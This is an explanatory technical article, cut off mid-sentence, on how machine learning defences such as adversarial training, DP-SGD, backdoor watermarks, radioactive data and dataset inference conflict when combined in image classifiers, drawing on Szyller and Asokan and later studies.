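# Conflicts between machine learning defences: what happens when privacy, robustness and watermarking protections are combined

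## The protections, how each is measured, and what counts as a conflict

Anyone who can query a machine learning model, copy it or feed it data can attack it. An attacker may alter an input so that the model gives a wrong answer, work out whose records the model learned from, or steal the model. Researchers have built defences against all of these. A defence here is a change to a model's data, training, weights or outputs that protects against one named risk. Its inventors usually test it alone, but a model in real use tends to need several defences, and some weaken each other when combined. Much of the evidence on these conflicts, especially from 2019 to 2023, comes from small image classifiers, which sort pictures into a handful of categories.

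Several defences can end up in one model without anybody planning it. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, describe a company that wants to protect its model against manipulated inputs. It buys training images from a vendor who has marked them invisibly, so that the vendor can recognise any model trained on them. It then hires a training service, which teaches the model a secret set of odd inputs and answers so that the service can catch customers who pass the model on or use a copy to set up a rival product. If the company also adds its own customer records, and privacy law obliges it to hide each person's contribution, the model has four defences with three different owners. The company can't simply drop the protection it values least, because two of them belong to other people. Szyller and Asokan argue that vendors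 and training services should say up front which training methods their marks will not survive.

### Manipulated inputs

Take a classifier f with weights θ, an image x and its correct label y. Training works by pushing down a number called the loss, ℓ, which is large when the model's answer is far from the label. An evasion attack runs this in reverse. The attacker looks for a small change r to the image that makes the loss as large as possible:

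maximise ℓ(f(x + r; θ), y) over all r with ‖r‖ ≤ γ

The limit γ is the perturbation budget. It caps either the largest change to any one pixel or the straight-line distance between x and x + r. If the model gets x + r wrong, then x + r is an adversarial example. Szyller and Asokan use an attack called projected gradient descent. It repeatedly changes the image by a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, moving the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it.

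Adversarial training runs the attack during training and fits the model to the altered images:

minimise over θ the average, over all training pairs (x, y), of [ the maximum of ℓ(f(x + r; θ), y) over ‖r‖ ≤ γ ]

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the defender solves the outer minimisation. The metric is robust accuracy, the share of adversarial examples that the model still classifies correctly. Szyller and Asokan set γ to 10/255 and measured a robust accuracy of 82% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes (50,000 for training, 10,000 for testing). The protection covers only changes up to γ, because the model wasn't trained on larger ones.

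Robust accuracy also depends on the attack used to measure it, and a badly tuned attack makes any defence look good. A robust accuracy of 82% is high for a network as small as the one they used, and a stronger attack would probably lower it. In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) took more care. They ran several variants of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and kept the lowest score. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 8% to 77% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, but from 0% to only 37% on UTKFace, a set of face photographs that their model sorted by age.

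### Leaked training data

Models tend to behave differently on records they were trained on, usually by making predictions with more confidence. Membership inference uses that difference to test whether a given record was in the training data. If the training data came from a clinic's patients, a positive result reveals that somebody was a patient there. One way to score the attack is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen training record above a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

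Differential privacy limits every attack of this kind with a mathematical bound. Let A be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and for any set Q of possible trained models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ Q] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[A(D′) ∈ Q] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's record can make any outcome of training at most exp(ε) times more likely, plus a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. Szyller and Asokan train with ε = 3, which allows a factor of about 20, a weaker guarantee than the word "private" might suggest. They set δ to one in 100,000 for CIFAR-10 and one in a million for their other two datasets.

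The usual way to get this guarantee is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Ordinary training takes a batch of records, computes for each one the gradient (the direction in which the weights should move to reduce that record's loss), averages the gradients and takes a step. DP-SGD changes two things. It first clips each record's gradient gᵢ to a maximum length C:

ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖ / C)

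With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, while a gradient of length 0.4 passes through untouched. Then the algorithm adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients before it updates the weights, where B is the number of records in the batch, η is the step size and z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC in every coordinate:

θ ← θ − η · (1/B) · (Σᵢ ḡᵢ + z)

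Each record can change the sum by at most C, and the noise is scaled to C, so the effect of any one record is hard to detect. The combined effect of typical records stays fairly clear despite the noise, because thousands of them shift the sum in roughly the same direction. An unusual record doesn't have thousands of similar records adding to its effect, so the noise is more likely to hide it.

ε comes from adding up the privacy loss over all training steps. Adding more noise lowers it, while training for more steps raises it. Duddu and colleagues used a clipping length of 1 and a noise multiplier σ of 1 on both their datasets but got ε = 1.36 on Fashion-MNIST and 2.89 on UTKFace. This is probably because UTKFace has about a fifth as many training images, so each image is used in a larger share of the steps.

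### Stolen models and borrowed data

A thief can copy a model's file, for instance by breaking into a device or bribing an employee. A thief without access to the file can send the model many queries and train a substitute on its answers, which is called model extraction. Both are hard to prevent, so most work in this area aims to prove ownership afterwards.

Backdoor watermarks use a method from data poisoning attacks, in which an attacker adds malicious records to the training data. If those records all share a pattern, such as a white square, and a label chosen by the attacker, the model learns to give that label whenever the pattern appears and behaves normally otherwise. This behaviour is called a backdoor, and it is measured by the attack success rate, the share of patterned inputs that get the attacker's label. A model's owner can deliberately plant a backdoor as a watermark. Szyller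 and Asokan added 100 pictures of traffic signs with random labels to the training data of their CIFAR-10 models, so a stop sign might be labelled a frog. These pictures and their labels are the trigger set. The model can't learn the labels from CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, so it has to memorise each one.

To check a suspect model, the owner submits the trigger set and counts how many answers match the secret labels. That share is the watermark accuracy. An innocent model would match some by luck, and the probability of luck is easy to work out. For n triggers, m classes and k wrong answers, the chance that random guessing does at least as well is

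Σ (from i = 0 to k) of (n choose i) · ((m − 1)/m)ⁱ · (1/m)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

With 100 triggers and ten classes, the probability that an unwatermarked model reaches 97% watermark accuracy by random guessing is about 10⁻⁹². Cutting the trigger set to 25 raises it to about 10⁻¹⁸, which should still be low enough to convince a court.

Radioactive data protects a dataset instead of a model. Its owner alters some of the images, a tenth of them in Szyller and Asokan's experiments, by amounts too small to see. An optimisation much like the search for adversarial examples chooses the alterations, and it nudges many images in a few shared directions. Those images keep their correct labels. A model that has never met the marked images finds them slightly harder than clean ones, while a model that trained on them finds them easier. The owner therefore takes pairs of clean and marked copies of the same image and computes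 the average of

(loss on the clean copy) − (loss on the marked copy)

A score above zero suggests that a model was trained on the data. In Szyller and Asokan's experiments, models without other defences scored 0.28 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.19 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.20 on CIFAR-10.

Duddu and colleagues distinguish data watermarks from model watermarks by what each should detect. If someone trains a new model from scratch on the owner's dataset, a data watermark should flag that model, because the owner's complaint is about the data, but a model watermark should not, because the model is independent work.

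Dataset inference is a fingerprint because it adds nothing to the model or the data. It works because training tends to push a model's decision boundary, where its answer changes from one to another, away from the training records. Those records therefore sit further from the boundary than unseen ones, and a stolen copy inherits some of this difference. The owner measures the distances for training and test records on the original model, then trains a small second model to tell the two groups apart. The version that Szyller and Asokan use needs only the model's answers. It moves away from a record in random directions and measures how far it gets before the answer changes. To test a suspect model, the owner takes the same measurements on it with some of the original training records and runs a statistical test. This gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this strong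 if the suspect had no connection to the data. A small p-value leads to an accusation of theft, but it measures only the strength of the test result and doesn't establish that the accusation is right.

### A test for conflicts

Szyller and Asokan turn the loose idea that two defences get along badly into something one can check. Train some models with only defence A, some with only defence B, and some with both. The pair conflicts if any of the following happens:

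- A's metric is worse with both defences than with A alone, by more than a threshold for A.
- B's metric is worse with both defences than with B alone, by more than a threshold for B.
- Ordinary accuracy is lower with both than with a single defence, by more than a threshold for accuracy.

Identifying a conflict requires comparing the combination with each defence used alone, because a watermark that never worked well on a network can't be said to conflict with anything there. For accuracy, Szyller and Asokan use the lower of the two single-defence scores as the upper limit for the combination.

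They count a conflict when accuracy or robust accuracy drops by more than 10 percentage points, or watermark accuracy by more than 30. The two statistical ownership tests have fixed cut-offs instead. Dataset inference fails if its p-value is above 0.001, and radioactive data fails if its score is below 0.01. DP-SGD has no threshold because the training settings fix ε in advance, so a conflict with it can only show up as damage to accuracy or to the other defence. The rules are listed below with the CIFAR-10 results for each defence on its own. An unprotected model reached 92% accuracy.

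| Defence | Metric | Score alone | Accuracy with this defence only | Conflict if, in combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | robust accuracy | 82% | 88% | it drops by more than 10 points |
| DP-SGD | (ε, δ) | (3, 10⁻⁵) | 38% | no separate rule |
| Backdoor watermark | watermark accuracy | 97% | 82% | it drops by more than 30 points |
| Radioactive data | loss difference | 0.202 | 85% | it falls below 0.01 |
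| Dataset inference | p-value | below 10⁻³⁰ | 92% (model unchanged) | it rises above 0.001 |

Scores also vary from one training run to the next, so Szyller and Asokan trained each single-defence model five times and each pair ten times, over 1,000 models in all. They first tested whether the combined models' scores differed from those of the single-defence models. If so, they tested whether the difference could be shown to stay within the threshold. A statistically significant drop therefore does not count as a conflict if it is shown to be that small.

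### Other thresholds, other verdicts

Szyller and Asokan say that acceptable thresholds depend on the application, and one of their results shows how much a one-point change in the threshold can matter. When they combined adversarial training with the ownership tests, average accuracy stayed close to the single-defence level. For Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, though, they could not show that the drop was within 10 points (p = 0.15 and 0.07, where they needed 0.05). They could show that it was within 11 points (p = 0.005 and 0.002), so they declared no conflict over accuracy. That reading is defensible, since failing to prove a drop is small is different from proving it is large, but it departs from the threshold they had set.

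Other groups define a conflict differently. Duddu and colleagues count one if any defence's metric is worse than its single-defence value on at least one dataset, and they don't consider ordinary accuracy. Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026), whose *Landseer* software framework automatically runs many combinations of defences, call a change moderate above 2% and severe above 5%. If a pair of defences lowered robust accuracy from 82% to 75%, Szyller and Asokan would report no conflict, Duddu and colleagues would report one, and Sharma and colleagues would call it severe. Szyller and Asokan are stricter than Duddu and colleagues about dataset inference. They would count a p-value of 0.01 as a failure, while Duddu and colleagues accept any p-value below 0.05.

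None of these thresholds is based on what a defence is for. If watermark accuracy fell the full 30 points, from 97% to 67%, the probability of reaching 67% by luck would still be only about 10⁻⁴² by the guessing formula above. The owner could prove ownership as well as before, but would have less margin if the thief then tried to remove the watermark. Under the strictest thresholds, noise could be counted as a conflict. When Sharma and colleagues checked whether published defences reproduced, they accepted deviations of up to 3% as ordinary variation between runs, yet their label for a moderate conflict starts at 2%. A verdict based on a change that small needs repeated runs to be reliable.

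Szyller and Asokan use ε as the measure of DP-SGD's privacy, while Sharma and colleagues run membership inference attacks on the trained model and report the AUC. ε is a guarantee that covers every possible attack, whereas the AUC measures how well one attack performed. The two groups reached opposite conclusions about combining private training with fingerprints, and Sharma and colleagues say the difference in metrics is one reason the results are hard to compare.

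### Costs and side effects that are not conflicts

Most defences lower accuracy even when used alone. The largest drop in the table is from DP-SGD, which cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92% to 38%. Szyller and Asokan explain that they chose a network that could support all three ownership tests, and that other private methods do better. If adding a watermark to the DP-SGD model lowered its accuracy to 30%, the combination would still pass the accuracy condition, because it would be only 8 points below DP-SGD alone, even though the model would be too inaccurate to be useful. "No conflict" in a results table therefore means that the second defence did little further harm. Judging whether the model is still useful requires comparing it with the unprotected baseline.

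A single defence can also change a risk it was not designed to address. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) call these effects unintended interactions in their survey, *SoK*. Their leading example is adversarial training, which makes models harder to fool but also makes membership inference easier. The conflict test would not detect this because no second defence is involved. If the company in the opening example used adversarial training alone, its customers' records could become more exposed while every metric it tracked looked fine. The term also covers cases where a defence lowers an unrelated risk.

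Duddu and colleagues conjecture that two properties of models underlie most of these effects. One is overfitting, the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. The other is memorisation, which they define for a single record as the probability that the model gives the record's label after training with it, minus the same probability after training without it. For a stop sign labelled "frog", that difference should be close to one, since a model that has never seen the label is unlikely to predict it. Backdoor watermarks need this kind of memorisation, and differential privacy caps it. At ε = 3, the cap still allows a single record to raise the probability of its label from 1% to about 20%, or from 5% to near certainty. The formal guarantee therefore leaves some room for a watermark, although the clipping and noise applied at every training step may leave much less.

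## Private training and model watermarks

DP-SGD makes a watermark harder to learn because it clips the gradients of the trigger images at each training step. Nothing else in the training data supports labelling a stop sign "frog", so the model's loss on that picture stays high long after it has learned to recognise real frogs, and a high loss gives a long gradient. In ordinary training, this long gradient forces the model to learn the label. A trigger whose gradient has length 20 moves the weights as far as twenty ordinary images whose gradients have length 1 and point in the same direction. If every gradient is clipped to length 1, the trigger has no more influence than any other image in a training set of 50,000.

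The noise hides much of the trigger signal left after clipping. Suppose training draws batches of 500 from 50,000 images, runs for 10,000 steps and uses a noise multiplier σ of 2, which gives an ε close to 3. Each image is used in about 100 steps. If a trigger's clipped gradient always pointed the same way, its contributions would add up to 100 times the clipping limit. The noise along that direction partly cancels out, but after 10,000 steps its standard deviation is still 2 × √10,000 = 200 times the limit. The trigger's total contribution is therefore half the size of a typical random fluctuation. Real gradients change direction as the model learns, so this is only a guide to the scale.

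The ratio of push to noise is q√N/σ, where q is the share of the data in each batch and N is the number of steps. Roughly, ε rises and falls with this ratio. DP-SGD processes triggers and customer records in the same way, so hiding the records also hides the triggers.

### What the experiment found

Szyller and Asokan predicted a conflict for this reason, then tested the prediction in ten runs per dataset, with ε = 3 and 100 triggers. The triggers were pictures of clothes for MNIST and digits for Fashion-MNIST. The last column below applies their verification formula to their averages, with 100 triggers and ten classes, and does not appear in their paper.

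| Dataset | Accuracy with DP-SGD only | Watermark accuracy without DP-SGD | Watermark accuracy with DP-SGD | Chance of reaching that score by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% | 97% | 36% | about 3 in a trillion |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86% | 99% | 30% | about 1 in 40 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 38% | 97% | 12% | about 30% |

All three drops far exceed the 30 points that Szyller and Asokan allow. Adding the watermark to DP-SGD had little effect on accuracy, which stayed within a point of the accuracy of DP-SGD alone.

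The CIFAR-10 result is the weakest evidence, although it looks the most dramatic. With DP-SGD alone, the model misclassified 62% of ordinary photographs. A model that learned so little about its main task would probably struggle to memorise anything, so its failure on the triggers is weak evidence about watermarks in particular. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST results are stronger evidence because those private models learned the task well and still missed about two thirds of the triggers.

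### Proving ownership with a weakened watermark

Szyller and Asokan conclude that DP-SGD destroys the watermark's performance. This is clearly right for CIFAR-10, where 12 correct answers out of 100 would not support an ownership claim, but too strong for the other two datasets. A random guesser gets 36 or more right about 3 times in a trillion, so the average MNIST model still provides good evidence of ownership, although it fails the conflict test by a wide margin.

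An owner could set the threshold for passing according to the acceptable risk of a false accusation. *WAFFLE* (2020), a watermarking method for models that several parties train together, computes its threshold from the number of triggers and the number of classes. With 100 triggers and ten classes, the probability of getting at least 28 correct answers by chance is below one in a million. At this threshold, the average private model passes on MNIST and, narrowly, on Fashion-MNIST.

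An owner has only one model, though, and can't average over ten. Watermark accuracy on Fashion-MNIST had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs. A model one standard deviation below the average would get 25 triggers right, which random guessing would achieve about once in 75,000 attempts. A model two below would get 20, which guessing would achieve about once in 500. The averages are a little uncertain too. Szyller and Asokan's slides for a talk on the same work, *Conflicts Between ML Security/Privacy Techniques*, give 30% for MNIST and 28% for Fashion-MNIST.

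The private model's watermark also has little margin against a thief who tampers with the model. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further on new data) weakens backdoor watermarks. A 16-point loss from fine-tuning would leave an ordinary MNIST watermark at 81% but the private model's at 20%.

All these probabilities assume that an innocent model guesses at random, but real models don't. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained without traffic signs may well label most of them as trucks. The CIFAR-10 runs suggest a similar bias, because their watermark accuracy varied by only about 1 point, whereas independent guessing would give a standard deviation of about 3. If the ten runs shared a trigger set, the models probably gave much the same wrong answers.

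Despite this objection, the formula holds as long as the labels are random, even if the suspect model's predictions are not. When the owner draws each label uniformly and without reference to the suspect model, a model that classifies every sign as a truck matches each label with probability one in ten, the same as a model that guesses at random.

A dishonest owner could break that condition by choosing triggers after seeing the suspect model, keeping only pictures that the model already labels the way the owner wants. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, prevent this with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The owner fixes the trigger set in advance and cannot swap it later.

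The formula also fails for watermarks that use a single label. *OVLA* (2023) describes a common design in which the owner pastes a pattern, such as a small yellow square, onto images and trains the model to give them all the same answer. An independently trained model biased towards that answer could score well above one in ten, so the owner would first have to measure how such models respond to these images.

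### Why the privacy guarantee is not the obstacle

The definition of differential privacy does not by itself rule out a watermark in a private model. It compares datasets that differ in one record, whereas an owner wants to distinguish a dataset with 100 triggers from one with none. If the triggers are removed one at a time, each removal can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e³, so removing all 100 can change it by a factor of up to e³⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰.

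A model not trained on the triggers would match all 100 labels by chance with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Multiplying that by 10¹³⁰ gives an upper limit of 10³⁰, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. This calculation leaves out the allowance δ, which also grows with the size of the group. With the values of δ in this experiment, the δ term makes the bound uninformative after five or six records.

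Considering each trigger separately gives a stricter limit. A model trained without one particular trigger, but with the other 99, gives the wrong label for it with probability 0.9, because the label is random. Adding that trigger to the training data can reduce this probability by a factor of at most e³ (about 20), to 0.045. For any training procedure with ε = 3, average watermark accuracy therefore cannot exceed about 95.5%. This limit rules out a perfect watermark but is far above 36%.

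Stronger privacy lowers the maximum trigger accuracy. When ε is small, the tighter limit is on the probability of the right label. A model that never saw a trigger gives that label with probability 0.1, and training on the trigger can multiply this by at most exp(ε). The maximum is therefore about 27% at ε = 1 and 11% at ε = 0.1. Even 27% could be enough to detect a watermark with more triggers, since random guessing on a set of 1,000 would reach it less than once in a quadrillion attempts. The theorem alone therefore allows a detectable watermark at ε = 3 and even at ε = 1, and the conflict comes from how DP-SGD meets its guarantee.

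DP-SGD clips each record's gradient and adds noise at every training step. *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) points out that the standard analysis assumes an unusually powerful attacker who sees all the intermediate noisy gradients. Someone testing the finished model sees only the end result, which usually reveals much less about an ordinary record than ε permits. The paper also shows that when DP-SGD training starts from a pretrained model with tampered weights, it can leak almost as much about a record as the bound allows. In principle, an owner could prepare the starting weights in a similar way to help a watermark leave a stronger trace, but this would put the privacy of everyone else in the dataset at risk.

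### Why radioactive data survives

Szyller and Asokan expected DP-SGD to weaken radioactive data too, perhaps making it useless. It lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.091 on MNIST, from 0.191 to 0.11 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.202 to 0.19 on CIFAR-10. All three scores stayed far above the cut-off of 0.01, so they concluded that there was no conflict.

Their explanation is that the marked images reinforce one another. The 100 images in a trigger set must be learned separately, because learning to label one stop sign a frog doesn't help with the next, which may be labelled a ship. The marks in radioactive data all lie along a few shared directions, so the marked images push the weights the same way. In the earlier illustration, a lone trigger contributed 100 against noise of 200. A tenth of the training set is 5,000 images. Even if only a hundredth of each clipped gradient lay along a shared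 direction, these parts would add up to 5,000 against the same noise of 200.

Differential privacy allows a model to learn a radioactive mark, just as it allows a model to learn what thousands of ordinary records have in common. The mark shows that somebody used the dataset, but not that any particular image was in it.

*Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) uses the same principle to protect people who write with a language model. Its watermark limits how much evidence any single text can provide that a model wrote it, while still allowing an estimate of how common machine-written text is in a large collection. At ε = 1, the mean squared error of that estimate was 0.0019, or a typical error of about 4 percentage points. With only 100 student-style essays and a weaker privacy guarantee (ε = 2), it was 0.0113, or about 11 points.

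The radioactive data result has some weaknesses. The shared-direction argument doesn't explain why the mark lost least on CIFAR-10, where the combined model classified only 35% of photographs correctly. The score there may reflect something besides training on the marks. Testing a private model trained on clean images would settle this, but the published results include no such control. Sharma and colleagues tried to include radioactive data in their 2026 retests but gave up because they could not fix problems with the code.

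The finding of "no conflict" is also open to dispute. Duddu and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that differential privacy can conflict with data watermarks as well as model watermarks. On MNIST the mark lost two thirds of its strength, and a similar loss might leave the mark too weak to be useful to an owner with a smaller share of marked images.

If shared directions are what matters, a backdoor watermark that puts one pattern and one label on thousands of images should also survive, but the evidence for this is less encouraging. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) studied the same mechanism as an attack that the model's owner wants to stop, and found that DP-SGD can make models robust to such backdoors on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

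PATE, another private training method, can also interfere with a watermark. It trains several "teacher" models on separate parts of the data, and they then label examples for a "student" by a noisy vote. A trigger in one teacher's share of the data has little influence on that vote. Whether a patterned watermark survives probably depends on how many images carry it, and an owner should test this before relying on one.

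### Changing the settings

Szyller and Asokan tried the simplest repair, which is to accept slightly weaker privacy, but watermark accuracy stayed below 50% at all three values of ε they tested. They considered raising ε by half, from 3 to 4.5, too permissive, so they probably searched a narrow range. Larger trigger sets helped more, and a smaller set of 25 made the conflict worse, but no size removed it on any of the three datasets.

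They judged this by watermark accuracy, but a larger trigger set also strengthens the evidence when accuracy stays the same. A model without the watermark would score 12% or more by luck about 30% of the time with 100 triggers, about 2% of the time with 1,000 and less than once in a billion with 10,000. The owner cannot enlarge the set indefinitely, because 10,000 mislabelled pictures in a training set of 50,000 would themselves damage the model.

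According to Szyller and Asokan's slides, raising the clipping length C worked better than raising ε, and longer training also helped, but neither was sufficient. This may be because a higher C restores some of the triggers' extra weight relative to ordinary images, but DP-SGD scales the noise to C, so a trigger gains nothing relative to the noise.

More accurate private training methods may be no more compatible with watermarks. Szyller and Asokan discuss ScatterDP, which converts images into a fixed set of frequency features and trains only a small classifier on them with DP-SGD. They argue that this classifier is too small to memorise a trigger set, and that a larger one would lose the method's accuracy advantage. They count this as a conflict without having tested it experimentally.

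### Training the trigger set separately

Keeping the triggers out of DP-SGD was the repair that worked. Szyller and Asokan trained the model on the main dataset with DP-SGD and used a second, ordinary optimiser to train the same weights on the trigger set. Watermark accuracy rose to 97% on MNIST and 99% on Fashion-MNIST, the same as without private training. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 12% to 67%. Accuracy on the main task did not fall.

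CIFAR-10 is still listed as a conflict because watermark accuracy fell from 97% to 67%, the full 30 points allowed, and the statistical test could not show that the drop was smaller. In practice the problem is gone, because chance cannot plausibly explain 67 correct answers out of 100. However, the CIFAR-10 model is only 39% accurate, so few people would want to steal it.

Szyller and Asokan then ask, but do not settle, whether the result is still a private model. DP-SGD's privacy guarantee depends on restricting every update to the weights, and the trigger updates are unrestricted. But they note that researchers routinely pretrain on public data without protection before training privately on sensitive records, and that the triggers could count as irrelevant to privacy. In their slides, they add that the analysis of privacy loss is no longer tight.

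The customers in the main dataset fairly clearly keep the full protection of ε = 3 when trigger updates are added to DP-SGD. An outsider with the starting weights, the trigger set and every noisy gradient sum could replay the entire training run, computing each trigger update from the triggers and the current weights, and reach the same final model without seeing a single private record. The final model therefore can't reveal more about those records than the noisy sums do, and DP-SGD's guarantee already covers an attacker who sees all the sums. A loose analysis may overstate the leak, but its bound still holds.

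The argument depends on the trigger updates using no private data. If the owner used customer records to pick triggers, or mixed some customer images into the unprotected steps to maintain accuracy, the privacy guarantee for those customers would fail. Choosing the best of several finished models by their accuracy on private data would also leak a little information about that data.

The trigger pictures themselves get no privacy protection. The results show this, because watermark accuracies of 97% and 99% are above 95.5%, the highest accuracy possible for triggers with a guarantee of ε = 3. This does not matter for pictures of stop signs, but photographs of employees or patients would be a bad choice of trigger, especially because the owner may have to produce the set in court.

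A training service that plants the watermark can also abuse its access. It sees the raw records, which differential privacy protects only from people who see just the output of training. It could also use its unprotected updates to prepare the weights as *Privacy Backdoors* describes, so that outsiders learn nearly as much as the privacy bound allows. At ε = 3, the bound would still prevent outsiders' odds that a particular record was used in training from changing by more than a factor of about 20.

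### Marking before or after private training

An owner can also finish private training first and add the watermark afterwards, because the construction of Adi and colleagues works on an existing model. The same replay argument covers this order, again provided that the marking step uses only the triggers and public data. An owner could easily break that condition by accident, because mixing in the original training data is the natural way to keep the model accurate on its main task while training it on the triggers.

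Embedding the watermark before private training is riskier. An owner might pretrain on public images together with the trigger set and then fine-tune privately on customer records. Fine-tuning tends to weaken a watermark, so the private stage could remove it. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* found that retraining on the original clean data restored some of the lost watermark accuracy, even without showing the model the triggers again, and it proposes mixing such data into fine-tuning from the start. Here the original data would be public, so the owner could do this without any loss of privacy. The experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, and the noise in DP-SGD might change the outcome.

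Recent retests add little about combining watermarks with DP-SGD. Sharma and colleagues published fifteen pairwise comparisons with earlier findings, and none covers this pair. Their private models used an ε of 50, which allows one training record to change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. That formal guarantee is practically meaningless, so a watermark's survival at that setting would show only that it tolerates noise.

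Other recent designs avoid the problem by putting the watermark where the privacy noise does less harm. *PPFL-RDSN* (2025), a system for reconstructing images with a model that several clients train together, writes its mark directly into the weights. A secret key selects a set J of weights and a target value wⱼ for each, and training adds a penalty to the loss:

λ · (1/|J|) · Σ (over j in J) of (θⱼwⱼ − β)²

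Here θⱼ is the weight at position j, β is the desired strength of the mark and λ scales the penalty. An auditor who knows the key verifies ownership by averaging θⱼwⱼ over J and checking whether the result exceeds a threshold. The clients all push these weights in the same direction, so averaging their updates strengthens the mark, much as it does with radioactive data.

The penalty depends only on the key and the weights, not on any training record. As with separate trigger training, an owner could therefore exempt it from clipping and noise without weakening anyone's privacy. The paper doesn't test the penalty with DP-SGD, but it looks like a better candidate than a trigger set. However, the auditor must be able to read the weights, so they can't check a suspect model through queries alone.

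*Client-Cooperative Split Learning* (2026) applies the two defences to different parts of the model. The data owner runs the first layers and adds noise to their output, then passes it to other participants, who train the later layers. Each of these participants embeds a watermark derived from a cryptographic hash in its own layers. The first hash includes the data owner's noisy output, and each later hash includes the preceding participant's part of the model, so the watermarks form a chain that also records the order of the work. Because the privacy protection comes from noise on intermediate outputs, the design avoids the conflict between watermarking and DP-SGD but does not resolve it.

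## Adversarial training and watermarks in models and data

Adversarial training affects ownership marks in nearly the opposite way to DP-SGD. Private training ruined the backdoor watermark and left radioactive data readable. Adversarial training leaves the backdoor watermark intact and wipes out the radioactive mark. The intact watermark has a cost, though, because a model that carries one loses part of its resistance to adversarial examples. Szyller and Asokan tested both pairs in ten runs per dataset and got these averages:

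| Dataset | Robust accuracy, no marks | Robust accuracy with backdoor watermark | Robust accuracy with radioactive data | Watermark accuracy without → with adversarial training | Radioactive score without → with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 88% | 95% | 97% → 99% | 0.284 → 0.001 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 69% | 51% | 69% | 99% → 99% | 0.191 → 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 65% | 81% | 97% → 97% | 0.202 → 0.003 |

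Under their rule, a drop of more than 10 points in robust accuracy counts as a conflict. The backdoor watermark exceeded that limit on Fashion-MNIST (18 points) and CIFAR-10 (17 points). On MNIST the average drop of 7 points was within the limit, but the standard deviation across runs was 9 points, and a test on those figures can't show that the true drop is below 10 (p is about 0.16, and the threshold was 0.05). With radioactive data, robustness held, but all three scores fell below the cut-off of 0.01, which is also a conflict. Of the three ownership tests, only dataset inference did not conflict with adversarial training.

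Some of the loss in robustness comes from the loss in ordinary accuracy, since a model can't resist an attack on an image it already gets wrong. Adding the watermark to adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy from 87% to 80% on Fashion-MNIST and from 88% to 78% on CIFAR-10. But the share of correctly classified images that withstood the attack also fell, from about 79% to 64% on Fashion-MNIST and from 93% to 83% on CIFAR-10.

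In the opening example, the training service's watermark would make the company's model easier to fool, and the company's adversarial training would erase the data vendor's mark. The service would find that its watermark still worked and have no reason to look further, while the vendor might conclude that the company had never used its images.

### How the trigger set weakens the model

Szyller and Asokan expected adversarial training to weaken the watermark. Adversarial training smooths a model's behaviour, and they suspected that this would make it harder for the model to memorise watermark examples such as a stop sign labelled "frog". They also noted that pockets of unusual data might make adversarial examples easier to find, but they still called the result surprising.

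They don't explain why the watermark survives. A likely reason is that adversarial training, unlike DP-SGD, doesn't limit the influence of a single image. In their main experiment, the trigger images went through adversarial training like any others. The procedure altered each stop sign to increase the loss as much as it could within the allowed budget, while still training the model to label the sign "frog". The loss therefore stays high until the model gives that label to the stop sign and every image close to it. This should strengthen the watermark, but it also surrounds each trigger with a small region of wrong answers.

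They offer a conjecture about why robustness falls. A network converts an image into a list of features, and its final layer picks a class from them. Earlier work on backdoor watermarks found that trigger pictures and ordinary ones are indistinguishable in that final layer, even though they look nothing alike to a person. If a stop sign labelled "frog" is represented there much as trucks are, a small change to a truck image may be enough to make the network classify it as a frog.

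This conjecture is plausible, but they did not test it. The effect is also surprisingly large. A drop of 17 points on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images means 1,700 more successful attacks, or 17 for each of the 100 triggers. One check would be whether the attack's wrong answers match the label of a nearby trigger much more often than one time in ten, as they should if the conjecture is right.

Robust accuracy rose when Szyller and Asokan used fewer triggers and fell when they used more, so the triggers probably cause the damage. This supports the explanation above only indirectly, because other explanations of how triggers reduce robust accuracy would also fit the result.

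Szyller and Asokan also argue that a larger network would probably not help, because all their models reached a low training loss. But a low training loss only shows that a network has enough capacity to fit its training images, and these models lacked robustness on test images. Szyller and Asokan did not try a larger network.

### How adversarial training erases radioactive marks

Szyller and Asokan predicted that the radioactive mark would fail, but were unsure whether it would also harm robustness. They reason that adversarial training replaces every training image with an altered version, much like the marked ones, and so invalidates the owner's test.

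One of their experiments shows that this explanation is incomplete. When they trained the model on the marked images separately, without adversarial alteration, the mark still vanished, with scores rising only to between 0.002 and 0.004.

A fuller explanation comes from what the owner measures. Call the mark m, so that the marked copy of an image x is x + m. The owner's score is then the average of ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + m). If the mark is no larger than the perturbation budget γ, an attacker who starts from the marked copy could turn it back into the clean one by choosing r = −m. The owner's difference therefore cannot exceed what the best attack achieves:

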